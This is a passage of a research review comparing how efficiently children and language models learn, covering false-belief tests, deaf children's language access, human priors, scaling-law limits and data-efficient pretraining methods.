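Researchers began testing large language models on false-belief stories in earnest in 2023. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Other researchers objected that small changes to a story made the models fail. Tomer Ullman, for instance, made a container transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. The model he tested still answered as if the container were opaque, which suggested that it was relying on the familiar version of the story and not working out what the character knew.

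In a 2023 study, Sean Trott and colleagues wrote 12 new stories to avoid familiar plots. Each had 16 versions. The character was present when someone moved the object in half of them and away in the other half. They also varied which place the story mentioned first and last, so a model could not succeed just by picking the most recent one. They compared the probabilities that a version of GPT-3 gave to the two places as the story's final word, and asked 613 people to complete the same stories. The people chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time and GPT-3 about 75 per cent.

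In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56 per cent, and the best, from a model with 13 billion parameters, was 74.5 per cent. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The number of training tokens made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for size, but every model was trained on far more words than a child hears, so this result is little evidence about learning from small amounts of text.

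The strongest models of 2026 were not among the 41 tested. They are much larger than most of those models, so they would probably score higher, and failures by models from 2023 are a poor guide to their abilities. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) describes most classic tests from child psychology as trivial for frontier models when written out as text. However, many books and websites discuss the Sally and Anne story, so a correct answer to it may come from memory. Even new stories are easier than ordinary life, because the final question identifies whose belief matters. In a long conversation or a joint project, a model would have to notice for itself that someone had missed some information.

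High scores from models trained on trillions of words are also weak evidence about sample efficiency, because we can't tell from them how much of that text the models needed. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears provide better evidence.

### What small models learn about social life

The broadest test of social knowledge in small models is part of EWoK, the test of basic world knowledge on which models trained on recordings from children's homes scored at chance. Each item has two contexts and two statements, and each statement fits only one of the contexts, so a model can't succeed by always preferring the more common statement. For example, the contexts might be "Maria is Tom's boss" and "Tom is Maria's boss", and the statements "Maria gives Tom orders" and "Tom gives Maria orders".

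*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) breaks down the scores of GPT-BERT, the model that won the BabyLM Challenge that year. The last column gives the higher of the scores of two reference models trained on 100 million words. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Part of EWoK | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | Better reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions, such as helping or deceiving | 65.6 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
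| Social properties, such as being boastful or humble | 58.2 | 64.3 | 50.8 |
| Social relations, such as boss and subordinate | 51.6 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Properties of agents, such as believing and choosing | 50.7 | 52.7 | 50.1 |

GPT-BERT learned something about how people treat each other, and learned more from 100 million words than from 10 million. But it stayed close to chance on the part of the test that includes believing, which is the part most like a false-belief task.

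Even the 77 per cent may overstate GPT-BERT's social understanding. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) found that larger language models also did better on social interactions than on agents' properties or spatial relations. The social items may be easier, perhaps because words like "help" and "friend" often appear together. GPT-BERT also trained mostly on text unlike anything a child hears, and it processed at least 15 billion tokens in total by going through its training text at least about a hundred times.

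Other small models have learned less. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, most entries scored near chance on EWoK as a whole. Some scores were first reported as 60 to 70 per cent, probably because the scoring software chose the same answer whenever a model rated two sentences as equally likely. Correcting this lowered most scores to between 50 and 60 per cent. *Right Tool, Right Job* reports scores between 49.9 and 51.0 per cent for a French model trained on 100 million words, whether researchers left it unchanged, trained it on Wikipedia text chosen for the test, gave it dictionary facts or let it look up information. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) also reports near-chance EWoK scores for models trained on conversation and then by reinforcement learning.

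Dhole gave false-belief questions directly to two GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM text, with 11 questions for each kind of task.

| Task | Correct after 10 million words | Correct after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Object moved while someone is away | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Mixed false-belief stories | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Written version of the infant looking test | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

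The combined score rises from 27 to 33 out of 44, which could be an early sign of learning. But if each question had two possible answers, someone guessing would get at least 7 out of 11 about 27 per cent of the time. The questions in each set are also variations on a single original, so a model that happened to be biased towards certain words could get most of a set right. On one of the benchmark's tests of cause and effect, the model trained on ten times as much text got 2 questions right and the other got 9, which shows how unstable scores on such small sets are.

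### Deaf children who meet language late

Children learn about other people through language, but also by watching faces, following people's gaze and playing with others. Deaf children born to hearing parents often have these other experiences but little accessible language in their first years, so researchers can study what happens when children get access to language late.

These children also tend to understand false beliefs late. The delay might only reflect trouble following the story or the question, so researchers designed tests that use as few words as possible. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that the delay remained on these tests. Children's scores depended on their vocabulary and on how well they understood sentences that contain another sentence, such as "She thinks the marble is in the basket". Such a sentence can be true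 even when the belief it describes is false, which may help a child distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

Brain scans show a similar pattern. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* reports on 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, 12 of whom were first exposed to it up to seven years late. As children grow up, one region of the brain usually responds more selectively to stories about people's thoughts. In the 12 late signers, this region responded more as it does in younger children with similar language experience than as it does in native signers their own age.

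Deaf children at special schools in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first generation of signers did worse on a false-belief task than younger signers, who had learned a more developed form of the language. When tested again two years later, the older group had learned more signs for mental states and their scores had improved. Decades of watching people had not been enough for them to match the younger signers, but their understanding could still develop in adulthood.

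Some deaf adults never encounter an established language and communicate with gestures they and their families invented. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that a group of these adults could work out what another person sees. They also passed the false-photograph task, in which someone takes a picture, the scene changes, and the participant says what the picture shows. Hearing children pass this task at about the same age as the false-belief task, and both require keeping an outdated version of events in mind. But the adults did less well on the false-belief task, so their difficulty seems to be specific to beliefs.

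The link with language is stronger in some studies than in others. *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* reviews research in which late signers aged 15 to 28 still scored below hearing people. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age they learned to sign did not predict their scores on advanced tasks, such as understanding sarcasm. That study included only a few native signers and probably relied on written tests, so it may have missed a difference. Most of these groups are small. Children who lack language also miss out on conversation, gossip and explanations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the words themselves from the effect of the social life that comes with them.

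Together, the studies make it likely that people learn to reason about beliefs partly from language. Beliefs can't be seen, but people often mention what someone thinks when it differs from the facts. Text therefore gives language models some of the evidence children use, which helps explain why the models can do these tasks. But the studies don't show that language alone is enough, because deaf children who learn to sign also use their new language with other people. Trott and colleagues found that the models' word probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's.

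### What a fair test would involve

Researchers can compare models and people on grammar using tens of thousands of sentence pairs. But Dhole's false-belief tasks contain only 44 questions, and no child has answered them in the same form. There is not enough evidence to calculate a data gap between children and neural networks for social reasoning.

In a fair test, researchers would train models on different amounts of speech, up to about 27 million words, with few repetitions and no text that describes the tests. They would write new stories in pairs that differ only in whether the character can see the object move, and give credit for a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. Children aged three to five would hear the same stories and questions. The smallest amount of speech at which a model matched the four-year-olds would give the ratio of the data a model needs to the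 data a child needs.

Some of the models should also learn from video, with and without the speech, to separate what they learn through language from what they learn by watching. Gandhi and colleagues propose extending their benchmark to what agents see and believe, which would allow a wordless version of the test. The main obstacle is the training data, because CHILDES consists mostly of transcripts and the BabyView videos so far contain too little speech.

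## Prior knowledge, sensory experience and brain size as explanations

Three possible explanations for the data gap are that children and adults know more than a network does when they start a task, that children's experience teaches more than text or video does, and that brains are much larger than today's networks. Frank (2023) points out that such causes could work together. Experiments and arithmetic set rough limits on how much several of them can explain.

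### What people know before they start

An adult who tries an unfamiliar video game already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous, while a network with random parameters has to discover both by trial and error. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. In the game it used, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, takes a key and reaches a door. The researchers redrew the game in several ways to stop players from using what they already knew, and 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

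| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as an ice cream for a spike | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
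| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Players took 2.5 minutes longer when the researchers hid what the objects were, and nearly six minutes longer when they also hid where the objects were. General assumptions, such as the idea that things that stand out are worth investigating, therefore helped players more than knowing what a key is for. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many players gave up even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

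Prior knowledge explained only part of the gap between people and networks. The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of 2018, so Dubey and colleagues also made a simpler one. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. An agent designed to seek out new situations needed about 4 million actions for either version. Replacing the pictures therefore reduced the ratio of agent to human actions from about 1,300 to about 600. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold in the simpler game, as they did in the full one, the ratio would still have been above 100.

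That remainder reflects more than learning ability. People playing the redrawn games still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. The agent had a useful prior too, because its convolutional network treats things that look alike as if they behave alike. The agent needed nearly twice as many actions when the researchers made similar things look different. Later agents also learn from much less play.

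Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People learn at least some of these priors during childhood. Dubey and colleagues cite research in which two-month-olds already expected objects to move as connected wholes, but children did not recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Childhood experience may therefore explain why a teenager learns to drive quickly, but it does not explain how the child learned so much from that experience.

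### Learning one more skill

Trained language models also have a great deal of prior knowledge, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that they still don't learn further skills quickly. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring guides for models that have already trained on trillions of words, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If Patel is right, prior knowledge is unlikely to be the main explanation.

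The LessWrong essay replies that human learning should be compared with in-context learning. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once, much as an experienced programmer can, so little of the gap remains by this measure.

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared people with both kinds of machine learning on the same material. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Their 72 participants saw eight statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as that Lincoln was better than Presley, and learned which were true over 20 passes. The researchers also gave the statements to three language models with about 70 billion parameters each. They either kept the statements and answers in the prompt or fine-tuned the models on them, which is further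 training that changes a model's parameters.

| Learner | Repetitions needed to exceed 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| Models with the statements in the prompt | 2 |
| People | 10 |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 |

The participants then judged 40 statements, many of them new. People scored 90 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 86 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. Fine-tuned models scored 79 and 73 per cent. These models were always right about the original statements but did no better than chance when the names were reversed, so a model trained on the statement that Lincoln was better than Presley could not reliably infer that Presley was worse than Lincoln. Models given the statements in the prompt did better than fine-tuned ones but still worse than people, and made more mistakes when the ranking was unexpected.

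Many participants combined the statements into a single ranked list without being told to, and those who did made almost no mistakes. Models matched them only when the researchers put a similar list in the prompt. However, Han and McClelland excluded the 18 people who had not learned the original statements well enough, which raised the human average. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the speed of fine-tuning depends on settings the researchers chose.

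The experiment supports part of each argument. In-context learning was faster than human learning, which fits the LessWrong essay, but the effects of in-context learning are temporary. For lasting changes, the models needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people did, and those changes generalised poorly, which supports Patel. But 3.5 to one is a much smaller ratio than a hundred professors to one, and results from eight statements about chess players may be weak evidence about learning a profession.

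The mix of examples may also explain some of the difference. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught rules to 530 people and to transformers while varying how diverse and repetitive the examples were. People and networks responded to these changes in very similar ways, both when applying a rule to new cases and when recalling old ones.

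### What the genome can hold

A child's prior knowledge may also come from evolution. In Frank's account, infants may be born with some basic knowledge of objects, people and events, or with patterns of brain connections that let them learn it quickly. Some people go further and treat evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining, which would make it unfair to compare a newborn with a network that has random parameters.

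Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network's parameters. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but he appears to count each of its 3 billion base pairs as a byte. A base pair has four possible values, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel estimates that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, which take up 10 terabytes at 16 bits each, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

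So the genome can't specify the strength of each synapse separately, but it doesn't have to, because a short rule can produce a large and useful structure. An instruction to connect each cell to its neighbours, for example, is the same length whether it applies to a thousand cells or a billion. The genome's size therefore limits how much detailed knowledge evolution could have stored, but not how much a good general prior could help a learner.

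The genome could specify the brain's architecture, such as which regions exist and how they connect. Designers build a simple prior of this kind into convolutional networks. The genome could also specify learning rules, which determine how synapses change with experience. The LessWrong essay gives a reason to doubt that a better learning rule explains much. Researchers have devised several rules that a brain could plausibly use, and none trains large networks as well as standard methods do. This is weak evidence, because the brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of.

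The genome could also specify reward signals, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in other people's attention. Patel reports neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's argument that evolution's more important discovery was the goals it gave the brain's learning system. Even a compact reward can change what a child learns, by making the child look at faces or keep returning to a toy that does something surprising. Curiosity rewards have helped machines too. Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind program that received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. But it took billions of frames of play, so curiosity alone didn't make it sample-efficient.

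### Sensory, active and social experience

Frank's 2023 article also suggests that children learn efficiently because of the kind of experience they have. They can connect words with things they see, hear, touch, taste and smell. Much of the language they hear comes from conversations they take part in, and adults often simplify it for them. During pretraining, a language model can't ask questions or handle the objects described in the text.

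*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar view into a framework for explaining how children build a language from what they hear. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* gives the examples of children crawling towards new toys, exploring objects with their hands and mouths, and pointing at what interests them. As children learn to move and communicate, they can create new opportunities to learn. The framework is a guide for future theories and does not estimate how much data each activity saves.

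Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, emphasises exploration. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes how Gopnik distinguishes imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which requires looking at the world afresh. Gopnik's team tested AI models and four-year-olds on on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks but not others. Small children find such problems easy. The models tested are now at least three years old, so the comparison can't show what current models can do, but Gopnik still draws the contrast in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

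Blind and deafblind people provide a test of whether the amount of sensory data matters. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. He agrees with Patel that people born blind are nevertheless as generally intelligent as anyone else. If the volume of data were the main reason for human sample efficiency, they should learn far more slowly than sighted people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words spelled into her hand, and later earned a university degree and wrote books.

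Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites studies of blind people's abilities, and Keller could see and hear for her first year and a half. But a rough comparison is enough for the argument. People who receive a hundredth of the usual sensory data still learn far more than a hundredth as much, so most of what the eyes send to the brain must be unnecessary for general intelligence, even if it helps people learn what a zebra looks like.

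This evidence is consistent with explanations based on active and social learning. A blind child can still explore a room by touch, ask questions and find out what happens when a cup falls. Deaf children without accessible language lose much less sensory data than blind children, but they tend to be late to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Interaction with other people may therefore matter more than how much sensory data a child receives.

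Patel also argues that deaf people who use only sign language and writing take in far fewer words than hearing people and still become fully intelligent. This argument is less convincing, because a child with signing parents may see about as much language as other children hear.

There is still little direct evidence that interaction makes networks more sample-efficient. Frank notes that training with human feedback probably helped make ChatGPT good at conversation, but this training came after the model had read an enormous amount of text. Small models trained on dialogue and then by reinforcement learning still scored near chance on basic world knowledge. These experiments reproduced little of a child's social life, so they don't rule out interaction as an explanation.

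### How much data a larger model can save

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. If one synapse counts as one parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is about 20 times the size Patel estimates for a frontier model. The LessWrong essay argues that evolution favored large brains, despite the energy they use, because a short life limits how much data an animal can receive and a larger brain learns more from each experience.

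The scaling law, with its size penalty A/N^α and data penalty B/D^β, allows us to calculate the most that size could save. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best balance, called the compute-optimal point, a slight increase in size lowers the first penalty by exactly as much as the lost data raises the second:

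α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the total loss above the floor E is:

L − E = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now suppose that the model is infinitely large. Its size penalty is zero, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D∞:

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the largest possible saving:

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original Chinchilla exponents, an infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their corrected exponents give a factor of 7.1. Patel gives a factor of about 10, which is close enough for his argument. With the corrected exponents, a model only 20 times as large as the compute-optimal one would need about 4 times less data.

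Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the law's errors are largest when a model is very large or very small relative to its data. Their version adds the two penalties, raises the sum to a power k and then adds the floor. Reaching the same loss still requires the same sum, so k cancels out and the formula for the largest saving stays the same except for its exponents.

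| Fit | α | β | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, an existing set of training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The limit applies to models that start at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train smaller models on much more data, because small models are cheaper to run. The corrected fit gives a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens a size penalty more than five times its data penalty, so an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 170 times less data. Some of the gap for small models therefore comes from developers' choice to save on running costs.

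The LessWrong essay argues that small model size is a major reason why self-driving cars need so many miles of driving to learn. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. This difference would explain much of the need for data if driving follows a similar scaling law, but the essay assumes that it does without showing it.

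A more serious objection to Patel's use of the limit is that nobody has fitted the law at anything near the brain's ratio of data to parameters. The original Chinchilla runs trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A 13-year-old has heard about 133 million tokens, or one for every 750,000 synapses. Even if sensory experience is counted as 100 billion tokens, the ratio is only one token for every thousand synapses.

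The few runs closest to these proportions do not suggest a larger saving. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the law fitted them badly. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar computation. The reason is unknown, but these networks learned less from scarce data than expected. The limit also does not depend on how many parameters a synapse corresponds to, because it assumes infinitely many parameters.

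Loss is a poor way to compare models with people, though. Language models are already much better than people at predicting the next word, and a small improvement in loss could produce a large improvement in some other skill. The calculation therefore shows that size alone can't greatly reduce the data that current methods need to reach a given loss, but it is weaker support for Patel's further conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

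### How the authors divide up the gap

The LessWrong essay attributes most of the gap to comparisons that ignore differences in earlier learning, sensory data and size. It attributes the rest to a few missing methods, such as planning with a world model, replaying stored experience and continuing to learn after deployment. According to the essay, versions of these methods should work without a wholly new approach, though most would need more computation.

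Byrnes accepts that a teenager's driving lessons are not comparable with all of Waymo's data. His point is that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He argues that if one could, companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they did. He therefore thinks the brain uses a kind of learning that AI researchers have not yet found. He concedes that it is coherent to see the brain as an enormous language model, but rejects the idea partly because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

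The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method had a 60 per cent chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Byrnes had already rejected the suggestion that cost or computer size is the only obstacle to such a system.

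Patel gives prior knowledge and size much smaller roles than the essay does. He thinks that evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, but that most of what a person knows comes from one lifetime of data. He also thinks AI has improved mainly because companies have collected and generated more and better data, and he sees little clear progress in how efficiently models learn from it.

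The essay is right that many of the largest ratios compare unlike things, but its appeal to sensory data is hard to reconcile with what blind people learn. The difference in size between brains and models explains more of the data gap for small models than Patel allows, but much less of it for the largest models than the essay suggests. Byrnes avoids having to choose a ratio by comparing a person and a machine given the same experience. But nobody has reported running the experiment he describes, so he bases his confidence about its result on what companies have chosen not to build.

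## Training methods that learn more from the same data

Researchers have found several ways to train a language model on less text without making it worse. Most cut the text needed by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and most use extra computation. Programs that learn to play games have reduced the data they need by larger factors, by practising inside a learned model of the game. All of these reductions are far smaller than the 110,000-fold difference between a 15-trillion-token training set and the amount of language a 13-year-old has heard.

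While fresh text was plentiful, companies had little reason to look for methods that learn more from the same data, because using more text usually cost less. That is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3 per cent a year.

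### Reading the same text again

The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit fades rapidly after about 40. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, got a similar result for two passes. A model trained on two passes through 200 billion tokens averaged 53.57 per cent on question-answering tests, and one trained on a single pass through 400 billion tokens averaged 53.65 per cent. Repeating text takes no more computation than training on the same amount of new text.

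Repeating the data too many times does harm. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, which is somewhat more than a child hears by age 13. After enough passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, fitting the training text so closely that it got worse at predicting new text. Making the model bigger did not solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each.

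ELC-BERT, which won the 2023 BabyLM challenge, did well after 450 passes over its training data, probably partly because it learned by filling in hidden words. Hiding different words on each pass changes the task, whereas a model that predicts the next word repeats the same task every time.

### Heavy regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training data. Kim and colleagues used a common form called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. The largest models in this experiment did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With the right setting for each size, loss fell steadily as models grew:

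L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this fit, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, while the best model with ordinary weight decay reached 3.75.

The researchers then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models in an ensemble all trained on the same text, but each started from a different random point and went through the text in a different order. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the lowest a single model could reach at any size. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns in the text. If both the number of models and their size grew without limit, the loss would fall to an estimated 3.17.

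The scaling law converts a lower loss into a saving in data. Suppose two methods have the same floor E and the same exponent β, and differ only in B. They reach the same loss when B₁/D₁^β equals B₂/D₂^β, so the saving is:

D₁/D₂ = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β)

Kim and colleagues estimated β at 0.23 to 0.24. With an exponent this low, a method that cuts B by a third needs only a fifth to a sixth as much data. They estimated that weight decay cuts the data needed by a factor of 2.29, and that weight decay and ensembles together cut it by a factor of 5.17. Both figures are extrapolations to infinite size. The best models they trained achieved factors of 2.09 and 3.75, respectively.

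If the formula holds, the saving is the same for any amount of data. But the largest amount tested was 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1's training set is more than 9,000 times as large.

Training this way takes far more computation. By the Chinchilla results, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have about 10 million parameters and see the data once. The best ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the researchers' rule for choosing the number of passes gives 16. Training it therefore took about 11,000 times as much computation, although the small model would have predicted text much less well.

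Running an ensemble also takes a lot of computation, but distillation can reduce the amount. The researchers used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

Kim and colleagues report their largest data saving, a factor of 17.5, for a Llama model that had already finished pretraining and was learning mathematics. Combining eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text gave an average score of 40.6 per cent on three tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings. Changing one of these, the number of examples processed at each step, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, so part of the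 saving comes from better settings rather than from combining models.

### Writing new text from old

A model can also write variations on its training text. Yang and colleagues first pretrain a model on a fixed collection of documents. They then find pairs of documents on similar subjects and train the model to write the second of each pair when given the first. The model next writes new documents based on ones drawn at random from the collection. Given a forum post about good coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. The researchers then train another model from scratch on the real and generated text together. Yang and colleagues think the first model has to work out what a document is about before it can write a related one. If so, the generated text contains information about links between documents, which ordinary pretraining misses.

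In their smaller experiment, every model processed 200 billion tokens in its final training run. The table shows the average scores on question-answering tests.

| Training text | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read 20 times | 47.7 |
| The same 10 billion, read 12.5 times, and 75 billion generated tokens | 50.0 |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2 |

The generated text gave 42 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text gave. In a larger experiment in the 2025 version of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, the share was 48 per cent, but the researchers had only 482 billion different tokens available for the comparison, less than ten times the 50 billion in the restricted set. The later conference version, which adds a model with 6 billion parameters, gives a maximum of 60 per cent.

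These percentages measure improvement in scores, not savings in data. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, getting 42 per cent of the improvement from 20 times as much text is equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much text. But if four passes over the same text are as good as new text, 50 billion tokens read four times would have done as well as 200 billion, and the whole improvement comes from the first fivefold increase. The generated text is then equivalent to having only 5^0.42, or about 2, times as much real text.

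The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the first model, search for pairs and generate the new documents. About 15 per cent of the generated documents in the smaller experiment contained factual errors, and 9 per cent in the larger one, compared with 2 per cent of real documents.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) stay closer to the original text. A small language model rephrases each document or changes its format, for instance into questions and answers. The researchers train this rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding good writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model being pretrained can still learn from. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the rewriter and generate a new batch with it.

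The experiments used 0.8 to 4 billion tokens, a tenth of what the Chinchilla results recommend for models of those sizes. Rewriting the text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much data as repeating it. With rewriting, the two larger models even did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of new text. But the rewriter was a language model that had already trained on far more text, and other trained models judged its work, so some of the saving may come from data that the token counts leave out.

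Companies have developed similar methods. DatologyAI, a training-data company, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that models trained on its generated text learned up to 7.7 times as fast as models trained on open web data. Yang and colleagues caution that when a stronger model writes the text, the trained model's ability soon levels off at that of the stronger model.

### Starting with patterns instead of words

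Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found a method that needs hardly any extra computation. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose states all update at each step, according to a rule that depends on each cell's neighbours. The researchers used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. The rule for each sequence of grids was a different tiny neural network with random parameters, so a model could predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too regular.

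The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity was mostly 4 to 6 per cent lower than in models trained without the patterns, which needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. For the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text, the patterns made up less than 0.2 per cent of the training data. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text instead of the patterns worked less well.

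Results on reasoning tests were mixed. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a broader set of tasks, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent.

The patterns contain no words or facts about the world, so the model seems to learn a general prior for finding rules in a sequence. The benefit depended most on the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. When Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the model to random values before training on text, resetting the attention layers reduced the benefit most.

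### Methods modelled on children

Some psychologists think that children learn grammar well because they can't remember much at once. A short memory makes a child concentrate on simple local patterns before longer ones. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested this idea on a small version of GPT-2 and 5 million words of speech to children. They made the model give less weight to distant words, using a penalty that increased with distance. The strength of the penalty, m, shrank with each pass through the text, t:

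m_t = m₀ × 0.6^t

By the tenth pass, the penalty had almost disappeared. The model scored 62.2 per cent on Zorro, compared with 56.5 per cent for a model with no penalty and 56.8 per cent for one with a constant penalty, but the gain was very uneven.

| Part of Zorro | No penalty, per cent | Shrinking penalty, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "any" and "ever" | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Case, as in "he" and "him" | 70.8 | 95.2 |
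| Agreement between subject and verb | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply) | 73.3 | 43.1 |

The overall score also rose by about four points when Mita and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, so the benefit does not depend on using text that resembles the way adults speak to children. The method needs almost no extra computation. Its success fits the suggestion that a toddler's limited memory is useful, and it worked better than most attempts to train on simple sentences first. But a model trained this way picked the wrong sentence in most ellipsis pairs, so the higher overall score does not simply mean that it learned more grammar from the same text.

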